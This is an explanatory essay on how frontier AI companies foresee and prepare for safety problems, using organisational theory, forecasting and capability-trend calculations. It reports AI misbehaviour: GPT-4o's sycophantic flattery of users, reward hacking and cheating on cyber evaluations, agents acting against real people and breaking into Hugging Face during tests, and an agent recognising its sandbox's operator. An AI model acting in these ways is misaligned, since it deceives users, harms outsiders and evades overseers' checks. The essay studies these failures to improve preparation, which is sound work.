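# How AI companies prepare, or fail to prepare, for safety problems they can foresee

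## What it means to prepare for a safety problem before it arrives

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People in and around these firms have spent years describing how such models could cause harm. A safety problem is foreseeable if someone in or near the organisation described it, with reasons, before it occurred. A company has prepared for a problem if, before the problem causes harm, the company has committed staff, computing power, leaders' time or a finished safeguard to it. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a model, such as monitoring, isolation or a change in training. Companies foresee more problems than they prepare for. Priorities and budgets partly determine which problems get staff and computing power, and scholars of organisations studied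 these influences in other industries long before AI companies existed.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, makes a good first example because the episode was short and the company wrote it up. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and fed their anger. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), leaves little doubt that the problem was foreseeable. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy by name, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the model.

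None of that work had become part of OpenAI's release process. OpenAI tested the update with its usual evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The update scored well, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user data. By Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about another day.

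Suppose the company had prepared. Some weeks earlier, an employee whose job includes work on sycophancy uses the existing research to build a test. It consists of a few hundred conversations in which the user is mistaken, furious, or about to do something rash, and it measures how often the model goes along. The update scores worse than its predecessor, so managers hold the release under a rule they agreed on beforehand, and engineers look for the cause before any user sees the problem. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause it, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. That makes the episode related to, though milder than, reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the intended task.

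OpenAI was partly prepared. It could restore the old model within about a day, which is a safeguard against many kinds of bad update, including ones nobody has thought of. OpenAI also maintains that real use reveals problems that tests miss, which is the argument for iterative deployment, or releasing systems in stages and improving safeguards in response to the problems found. This approach suits harms that appear within days and that a company can reverse. Sycophancy mostly fit that description, though restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad encouragement.

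### What preparation uses up

A company may go without even a small test of a few hundred conversations, partly because the test would take staff time and computing power from other work. Research teams train stronger models. Product teams turn the models into services and keep customers happy. Safety teams study how models cause harm and build safeguards, and security teams protect the models and the company's other systems. Leadership decides how to divide resources among them. Preparing for any one problem takes staff, computing power, leaders' time and calendar time, and these run out in different ways.

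Compute is the processor time that a company uses to train, run and study its models, and it is the scarcest resource for safety researchers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how a company divides a growing stock of chips among capability research, safety research and customers. He quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so chips given to one use are unavailable for the others. He starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. These shares are assumptions, not measurements of any company, but they illustrate the tradeoff. Doubling safety's share to 10 percent means taking a ninth of the customers' compute or a tenth of the capability researchers'. In Gan's baseline, the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so taking the chips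 from capability research slows that research by about 5 percent. The slowdown is modest, but it falls on a particular team in a quarter when that team has promised a model.

Staff shortages are better documented outside the frontier companies than inside them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns in technology firms. Awareness of the work had grown and much of it had become routine, yet practitioners often lacked the expertise, training and organisational support to do it well. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and they cover industry broadly, so they show that these problems are common but not how severe they are at OpenAI or Anthropic.

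Leaders' time is scarce because only a few people can delay a launch or move a thousand chips from one team to another, and every team wants to meet with them.

A company cannot recover lost calendar time. A safeguard's lead time runs from the decision to build it until a working version exists. In Gan's scenario, 18 months separate AI that can automate coding from AI that outperforms top experts generally. If a company began work in month nine on a safeguard with a one-year lead time, the safeguard would be ready three months after that period ended. More chips only partly make up for a late start. Installed compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts later has more of it, but Gan still finds that safety work should come early relative to customers' use of compute, because knowledge gained early lowers the danger in every remaining month. More people may not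 help at all. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) cite software managers' old discovery that adding programmers to a project often slows it down, because the newcomers have to coordinate with everyone else.

### Predictable surprises

A predictable surprise is a harmful event that an organisation had the information to expect and did not prevent. Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, professors at Harvard Business School, named the idea in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises* and applied it to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), Bazerman grants that nobody knew, and arguably nobody could have known, that terrorists would fly four airliners at New York and Washington. The American government did know that airport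 screening was lax and that hijackers had tried in 1994 to use an airliner as a missile. In such cases the details are normally uncertain, but the organisation has good reason to expect a disaster of roughly that kind.

Hindsight can make warnings look more significant than they were. NASA (2013), in an article on failed projects that borrows the term, observes that inquiries often find many letters, memos and reports that managers ignored. But investigators examine failed projects and seldom count the alarming memos in successful ones. If every large project produces such memos, finding some after a failure proves little about what the managers should have done. Bazerman in effect replies with the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that no scientific principle makes all alarming possibilities turn out benign. This is true, but it doesn't help a manager decide which of forty alarming possibilities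 to fund. The idea is safest when limited to cases where someone gave reasons for concern in advance, the organisation had the resources to act, and one can identify the point at which it stopped short.

Bazerman and Watkins argue that to avoid a predictable surprise, leaders have to recognise the threat, give it priority and mobilise people and money against it. Failing at any one of these steps is enough to let the disaster happen.

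When recognition fails, the people who could act do not understand that there is a problem. Often the knowledge exists but is scattered. Bazerman notes that before the attacks of September 2001, several American agencies each held some of the relevant information, but none had the specific task of preventing such an attack. The remedy is to look harder and bring the information together. A company can hire a red team to attack a system or plan and find its weaknesses before others do. It can also write new evaluations and study its near misses, the events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

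Further investigation does little for a company that already knows about a safety problem but doesn't make it a priority. Bazerman judged that the American government failed on climate change in this way, with officials putting more immediate concerns first despite a strong scientific consensus. At such a company, someone with authority has to weigh the problem against the next product launch and give something up. Companies can also try to settle part of the ranking before a particular launch date is at stake by publishing a safety framework, a policy that links levels of model capability to required safeguards.

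When everyone agrees that a problem is important but nobody is working on it, it needs a named person, a budget, a date and a route for escalation, rather than more discussion of its importance. Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to stop the activity, and a route for it is easy to leave out. Kroll and colleagues recall that engineers had repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but their warnings did not stop the launch. An early-warning threshold also helps get work started. It is a measured level, set below the dangerous one, at which agreed action must begin, and it defines what "serious" means in a promise to "deal with this when it gets serious".

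By OpenAI's account, sycophancy was mainly a failure to mobilise. People had recognised the risk and given it enough priority to begin related research, but nobody had carried that research into the release process. A larger red team might have added a few more testers who thought the model felt off, but the company already had some. It lacked a measure and a rule that gave their doubts weight against favourable user data.

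Real cases often don't fit neatly into either failing to notice a problem or noticing it and failing to act. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman describes coming under pressure to alter his testimony as an expert witness. He realised that this might have been witness tampering only six weeks later, when he read about another expert's similar experience. He thought such failures often fall somewhere in between. Busy people who partly notice something unpleasant tend not to enquire further. Organisations add a complication because their members know different things. A safety researcher may have recognised a problem and made it their top priority while the manager who schedules releases has never heard of it. The remedy depends on which of them had the power to act.

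### Why attention runs short

Research on organisations gives some reason to doubt that appointing conscientious leaders would be enough to solve all this. The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon argued in 1947 that people can attend to only a few of the alternatives and consequences they face, and that an organisation shapes their decisions by steering what they attend to. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) built this into a general account of how firms behave. It defines attention as the noticing, encoding, interpreting and focusing of time and effort on both issues (problems, opportunities, threats) and the available answers to them (projects, routines, procedures).

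Ocasio's argument has three steps. Decision-makers' actions depend on the issues and answers they focus on. Their focus depends on the situation they are in. The firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which situations they find themselves in and which issues come up there. For the second step, he relies on field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People dropped less litter in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still where a single piece of litter lay in an otherwise clean place, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. Ocasio infers that consistency in what people pay attention to comes more from their situation than from their character. Littering in a car park is very different from making decisions in a boardroom, and he presents his model as a framework rather than a full theory, but it is specific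 enough to use.

Ocasio's example is a committee meeting, where the place, documents, length, agenda and response deadline all affect which issues come to mind. A meeting to approve a model's release can work the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI's user tests produced numbers that anyone in such a meeting could compare. The expert testers' unease came out of sessions the company informally called "vibe checks", so the numbers could carry more weight even if nobody was careless.

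In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that organisations mostly look for new answers after something has gone wrong. A firm has an aspiration level, such as a sales target, and when results fall below it, managers start to look for something else to do. Cyert and March called this problemistic search, and some later scholars call it problem-driven search. *An experimental study of micro-level heterogeneity in problemistic search* describes the idea as a strong influence on current thinking about strategic change and tests it in a laboratory, where participants repeat a task and receive feedback on their performance. The hypothesis is that bad results push people from small adjustments towards more distant alternatives.

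In Cyert and March's theory, a company starts searching for solutions when it misses a target. Low revenue or a model's poor score on a coding test can trigger that search, but a safety problem that has not yet happened produces no bad results to trigger it. As the theory would predict, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process after it had withdrawn the update. A company can prompt an earlier search by setting a target for preparation, such as having a working monitor by a set date. If it misses that date, it can start searching before anyone is harmed. Cyert and March also noticed that people with a pet project look for a crisis it might solve. Safety teams are presumably prone to this too, so the problem that gets staffed may be the one that suits the company's existing tools.

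Together, the two theories imply that a problem without a deadline, an owner or a customer will tend to go without staff and compute, though neither says so explicitly. Work on the problem can always be postponed if it has no deadline, the delay causes nobody trouble at work if it has no owner, and there are no lost sales or complaints to show that anything is wrong if no customer is asking for a solution. Kroll and colleagues see the same bias in AI development generally, where internal goals reward releases and growth while safety reviewers lack a veto. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article that considers compulsory insurance for frontier AI companies, goes further and describes the competing firms as largely putting off catastrophic risks until they reach them. This judgement comes from outside the companies, from people proposing a remedy.

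Scarce attention also strengthens an objection to preparing for future problems at all. Kroll and colleagues reject framing risk around hypothetical future inventions, especially where it draws attention away from dangers in systems that people use now. If attention is as limited as Ocasio believes, company leaders who spend an hour on a speculative danger have an hour less for present ones. But sycophancy on that scale in a released product was also a speculative danger until the last week of April 2025. The objection is a stronger argument against choosing carelessly among future problems than against preparing for them.

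The prediction also doesn't always hold. In the same account of its release process, OpenAI reports that before launch it checks whether potentially frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, though ordinary customers don't ask for such tests. In April 2025, the company's safety framework covered those dangers and its launch process included a check for them, but neither covered sycophancy.

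## Listing the problems that can be foreseen and estimating when they will arrive

A company can only check for the problems on its list. It also needs to estimate when each problem will arrive, so that work on each safeguard starts early enough. Most methods that are good at finding problems give poor estimates of their timing.

### Ways of finding problems

Threat modelling is the most systematic way to start. Engineers pick something worth protecting, list who or what could damage it, and trace each route to the damage step by step, noting any obstacles. For example, suppose a company is testing an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) in a sealed environment. The agent might get through a flaw in the isolation software to the open internet, and from there to a stranger's computer. By tracing this route, the engineers can see where a safeguard would block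 it.

The method misses any route that nobody traced. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, learned this from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to measure how well models can hack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a security firm helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Even so, a mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems directly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models also found attack paths the builders had not deliberately placed there. A red team's attacks can find some of the missing routes.

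Reading the research literature takes little effort, and a good paper explains the mechanism behind a problem as well as predicting it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), for instance, explained why a system might game its reward and predicted that this would get worse as agents acted over longer periods. Papers of this kind tend to give the conditions under which a problem will appear rather than a date, but a company can still watch for those conditions.

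Sometimes people on a team already know about a problem but don't mention it. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem for this situation, and *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how a session runs. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down every reason they can think of. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been recorded. Afterward, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one session about software for planning air campaigns, someone who had said nothing in the kickoff meeting pointed out that the program would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

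Klein claims that imagining a failure as having already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, notes that the 1989 study behind this figure counted people's reasons without assessing their quality. Collins also describes a better test, by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), who put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that the plan had already failed, found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed.

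People also seem to go easy on themselves. In studies with 2,345 participants, Gandhi (2021) found that people who imagined their own failure tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than their own skill or effort. A safety team might likewise list a rival's surprise launch and leave out its own habit of postponing tests. Asking directly about the worst case may help. In an experiment with 72 people, *Improving Planning* found that this method and imagining failure produced similar numbers of reasons but different kinds, which is a reason to use both.

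Horizon scanning means regularly reading research papers, incident reports and rivals' announcements for early signs of change. It produces many more signals than anyone can follow up, as AISI's posts from 2026 illustrate. In March, AISI introduced a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run them. In April, it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. Later that year, it disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anyone who had flagged the March and April posts, both written by AISI's own staff, would have looked prescient, but they were among dozens AISI published that year, on subjects as far apart as voice cloning and office productivity.

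### How a list from 2016 has fared

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a good test of foresight because it is old, specific and closely connected to the companies in question. Its first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The paper covers accidents, meaning harm a system causes that its designer did not intend, and illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem on the 2016 list | What the robot might do | Closest match in 2025 and 2026 |
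|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations |
| Reward hacking | Shut its eyes because it earns reward for seeing no mess | AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations |
| Scalable oversight, or supervising work that is too costly to check fully | Learn from a cheap question, such as whether the user seems happy | OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the model flattered people |
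| Safe exploration | Try out mopping methods and put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | No clear match |
| Distributional shift, or conditions unlike those in training | Use office habits that are dangerous on a factory floor | AISI found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is |

Reward hacking is the clearest example of a correct prediction. Amodei and colleagues argued that it would keep occurring because its causes are general. A designer can usually reward only something measurable that correlates with the real goal, and the correlation can break down when a system optimizes hard for the measure. They also recognized that a careful engineer could not simply fix each case as it arose. Their prediction about oversight was almost as accurate. One of their examples of an easy substitute for proper checking was whether the user seemed happy, and nine years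 later OpenAI added a roughly similar reward.

The matches in the other rows are weaker. AISI's result on phrasing is a mild example of behaviour changing with the setting. Safe exploration concerns what an agent tries while it is learning, but AISI's incident happened during a test of a finished model. The incident is also an imperfect example of a side effect. AISI later described the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, as having pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on), which is more deliberate than a side effect such as knocking over a vase. An earlier check, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), matched three of the definitions to real cases and focused on aspects of those cases that such frameworks do not adequately address.

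The paper also suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses planted on purpose so that an alarm sounds if a system exploits one. It warned that a capable enough agent might recognize a trip wire and do harm elsewhere. The agent that identified AISI from inside a sandbox had not done that, but it had some of the knowledge it would need.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives a line each to security, abuse, privacy, fairness, transparency and policy, which it lists as related topics and leaves to others. A footnote illustrates abuse with a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. Hacking by AI models, the danger already described in that footnote, is now one of AISI's main subjects.

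The paper's five problems all concern a designer whose own system goes wrong. They leave out at least one serious problem, which is that another developer may release an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company can monitor people who use a model on its own servers, but nobody can monitor or recall a downloaded copy. This limits how long one company's safeguards can protect anyone, and the paper's heading of abuse covers misuse only in general, without raising the possibility. The paper also doesn't mention people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, which OpenAI's researchers were studying by 2025. It was written with robots, game-playing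 agents and speech recognition in mind.

Still, the list did well, considering that researchers built it from problems they could study at the time and deliberately avoided arguing from superintelligence. This weakens the objection by Kroll and colleagues that thinking about hypothetical inventions distracts from present dangers, since studying the flaws of current systems can help people foresee later ones.

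### Hindsight and the dated prediction

The table probably makes the list look better than it was, because anyone filling in the last column already knows what happened, and a heading as broad as "side effects" can cover many accidents. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated the chance of each of four possible outcomes. Others did the same after reading that a particular outcome had occurred, but most of them were given an outcome that had not.

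Students who knew no outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, compared with 57 percent among those who believed the British had won. Across six versions of the experiment, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Naming an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known without it.

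Attempts to replicate these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication in 2021 with 890 participants and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a company loses little by guarding against it.

Researchers can guard against misremembering a prediction by writing it down, with a date, before the outcome is known. Suppose that in March a researcher writes, "By the end of the year, an agent in one of our tests will contact an outsider without permission. I put this at 15 percent." Anyone who later remembers this as a confident warning or an idle remark can check the record. The record also preserves predictions that didn't come true. If the researcher makes twenty independent predictions at 15 percent, about three should come true. Ten would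 suggest that the researcher worries too little, and none might suggest that the researcher worries too much. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) gives neither dates nor probabilities for the problems it lists, so nobody can score it this way.

### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasting tournaments produce many dated predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of these concerned AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July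 2025. On average, experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent. For the gold medal, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 percent.

A company that prepared only for developments it thought more likely than not would have prepared for none of the four, whether it believed the experts or the superforecasters. If it had prepared for anything with at least a 20 percent chance, it would have prepared for three using the experts' forecasts and one using the superforecasters'. Test scores are not dangerous, but the same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to plan around the early end of a forecast rather than the middle.

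The four results come from the same few years of progress, so they may be little more than one surprise. The forecasters also overestimated carbon capture, which suggests they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. But a later survey again underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a programming test to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the test's problems.

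Errors in this direction reduce the time available for preparation. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at that 33 percent score and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. A company that trusted the median forecast would start work at the end of 2029, years after the danger had arrived. With an error in the other direction, the safeguard sits idle and its builders could have worked on another problem, but the company is protected while it waits.

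In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat the formula either. A company with a good measurement might therefore do at least as well by extending the trend as by asking forecasters.

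### Turning a trend into a start date

AISI's best-known measurement of this kind tracks hacking ability by the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It gives each model a fixed allowance of text to read and write, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time to estimate how many months it takes for this length to double, which is called the doubling time.

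Suppose a safeguard is adequate until models can complete tasks eight times longer than today's. Eight is two multiplied by itself three times, so the safeguard lasts for three doublings. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, which gives 24 months of protection. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which gives about 14. If a replacement has a lead time of 12 months, the slack, meaning how long the company can wait before it has to start, shrinks from 12 months to about 2. In general,

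slack = (number of doublings × doubling time) − lead time.

The time left fell by about two fifths, but the slack fell by more than four fifths because the lead time stayed the same. With three doublings, each month cut from the doubling time removes three months of slack, and a doubling time of 4 months leaves none.

Other estimates of the doubling time are shorter than AISI's 8 months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) estimated about 5 months in June 2025, well before AISI's figure. The safety research firm Lyptus Research later put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks, a wider field than hacking, AISI calculated 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. These studies use different tasks, and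 some set a lower bar for success, but the result of the same calculation depends heavily on which estimate a planner picks.

| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Time left (months) | Slack (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| Peters, June 2025 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 14.1 | 2.1 |
| METR's software tasks | 4.2 | 12.6 | 0.6 |

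The current figure is also hard to get. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* still gave the figure as eight months in December 2025. AISI made its February estimate internally and did not publish it until May. An outside company that waited for publication would by then have used up its two months of slack without knowing it.

By May, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both of AISI's trend estimates, and AISI could not tell whether they belonged to a new trend. The models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, but only six of those tasks took an expert eight hours or more. When AISI removed the limit on how much text the models could use, their success rates were too high for AISI to calculate the length of task they could complete. A company can avoid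 relying on predicted dates by starting work on a problem when a measured capability crosses an early-warning threshold, but only while its tests are hard enough to measure that capability.

AISI built harder tests, including Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time it was used. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* quotes Britain's AI minister as saying that the test was originally expected to remain unsolved until 2027. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that by 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

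The result does not show that the Astra models could break into a well-defended company, because the router mistake helped both of them, AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no human defenders were working against them. It also does not give a new doubling time. Zero Energy can still be used to compare the two models on effort, since Help Net Security reports that a typical run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. But both models succeeded every time, so a stronger model could not score higher on success rate.

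## Deciding which problems to work on now and which to leave

Even with a list of problems and rough dates for them, a company still has to decide what to start this quarter. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar difficulty for policymakers, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities can jump before anyone has good evidence of the risks they bring. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for firm evidence may have no time left to protect anyone. A manager with a dozen safety researchers to assign faces much the same problem.

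Four approaches have serious defenders. A company can start work early in every case, release systems in stages and learn from what happens, promise in advance to act when a stated capability appears, or leave much of the work for cheaper AI labour to do later.

### Starting early because no alarm will sound

The case for starting early draws heavily on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work, and alignment is the problem of making such a system pursue what people actually want. Yudkowsky was responding to people who thought AGI was too distant for alignment research to be useful yet and who proposed waiting until it was closer.

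Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

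Yudkowsky argues that the signs of approaching AGI will all be ambiguous. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people closest to an invention can be this wrong, those further away will do worse. Researchers also can't rely on their work starting to feel easy as a sign that AGI is near, because companies pay them to do whatever is still hard. Yudkowsky once spoke to a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

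People who prefer to wait should, he says, be able to produce a schedule showing what work they will start and how long before the danger arrives they will start it. Without one, he thinks, they are procrastinating. He also suggests spending a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they can devise with current technology, and publishing it even if it is bad. He has little faith that a shock will prompt companies to prepare, because an organisation that has mishandled clear warnings tends to mishandle the next one as well.

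One reader commented on the essay that people leave when an alarm rings partly because schools drilled them to. A field could likewise pick a milestone, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practise responding to it. This argument is stronger for a company, because a handful of people control the budget and don't need the whole profession to agree with them. A company also deals with narrower dangers than AGI, such as hacking, which it can measure. But measurements still leave room for argument, as the Zero Energy results did.

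A more damaging reply is that researchers who don't know what the dangerous system will look like may spend years on safeguards for a different one. Yudkowsky accepts that people will understand the problem better later, but denies that this is a reason to do nothing in the meantime.

### Releasing in stages and learning from use

OpenAI gives a fuller defence of iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company once pictured AGI as arriving at a single moment, when systems that had seemed harmless would be followed by one that could transform the world. If that were so, the only way to practise would be to treat current systems as more dangerous than they looked. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for months. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last. If that is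 right, the best way to prepare for the next system is to gain experience with the current one, and people outside the company get time to adapt.

Because real use reveals problems that tests miss, a team that waits for reports wastes less effort on imaginary ones. OpenAI also sees deployment as a means of defence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents, but that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

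David Robinson thinks that looking for problems and then improving the guardrails is no longer enough. According to The Indian Express, he worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports the essay's central claim, that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable."

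The first half of this is nearly a matter of logic, because if a company finds some faults only by exposing a system to the world, some faults will reach the world. The second half depends on what the system can do by the time a fault appears. Robinson's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Compared with the flattery of April 2025, it does look like growth, although two incidents are weak evidence of a trend. The incident also exposes a gap in the theory of staged release. The agents broke in during a cybersecurity test, so limiting which customers could use a product would not have stopped them.

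Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports Robinson's argument that AI companies may lose the chance to learn from mistakes as capabilities accelerate, and that if so, "the time for trial and error is over". He wants the companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that no single human error leads to catastrophe. He also wants new science to ensure that AI systems make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before the systems become much more capable.

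OpenAI said little about trial and error in its reply. It told reporters that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Mint, OpenAI also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch problem behaviour earlier in training. This defence depends on stopping in time, which requires someone to have decided beforehand what would justify a stop. OpenAI could have made a better point about Robinson's own examples. As Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes, nuclear engineering and aviation learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. AI companies can adopt the resulting habits of redundancy and planning without repeating those accidents, but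 they can't use those habits to predict what a misbehaving model will do.

### Promising to act when a capability appears

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposes a way to prepare for dangerous capabilities without agreeing on when they will arrive. An if-then commitment names a capability and the safeguards that must accompany it. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even developing it further, until it is.

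This kind of commitment is attractive because people with very different forecasts can sign it. Someone who thinks the capability is twenty years off expects it to be almost no burden, while someone who expects the capability next year gets a rule in place in time. The developer avoids slowing down for a danger that never comes, and it knows which tests and safeguards to prepare. Company safety frameworks largely follow this pattern.

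One difficulty is that warning signs can be ambiguous, like the smoke in Yudkowsky's example, and a company with a launch at stake can always find a reason why a test result doesn't quite count. Writing the test down in advance leaves less room for that argument but doesn't end it. Another difficulty is lead time. An if-then commitment requires a safeguard to be in place when the capability appears, and a company that starts building the safeguard only then will have to stop until it is ready. The commitment sets a deadline, but the company still has to work backwards from it to decide when to start.

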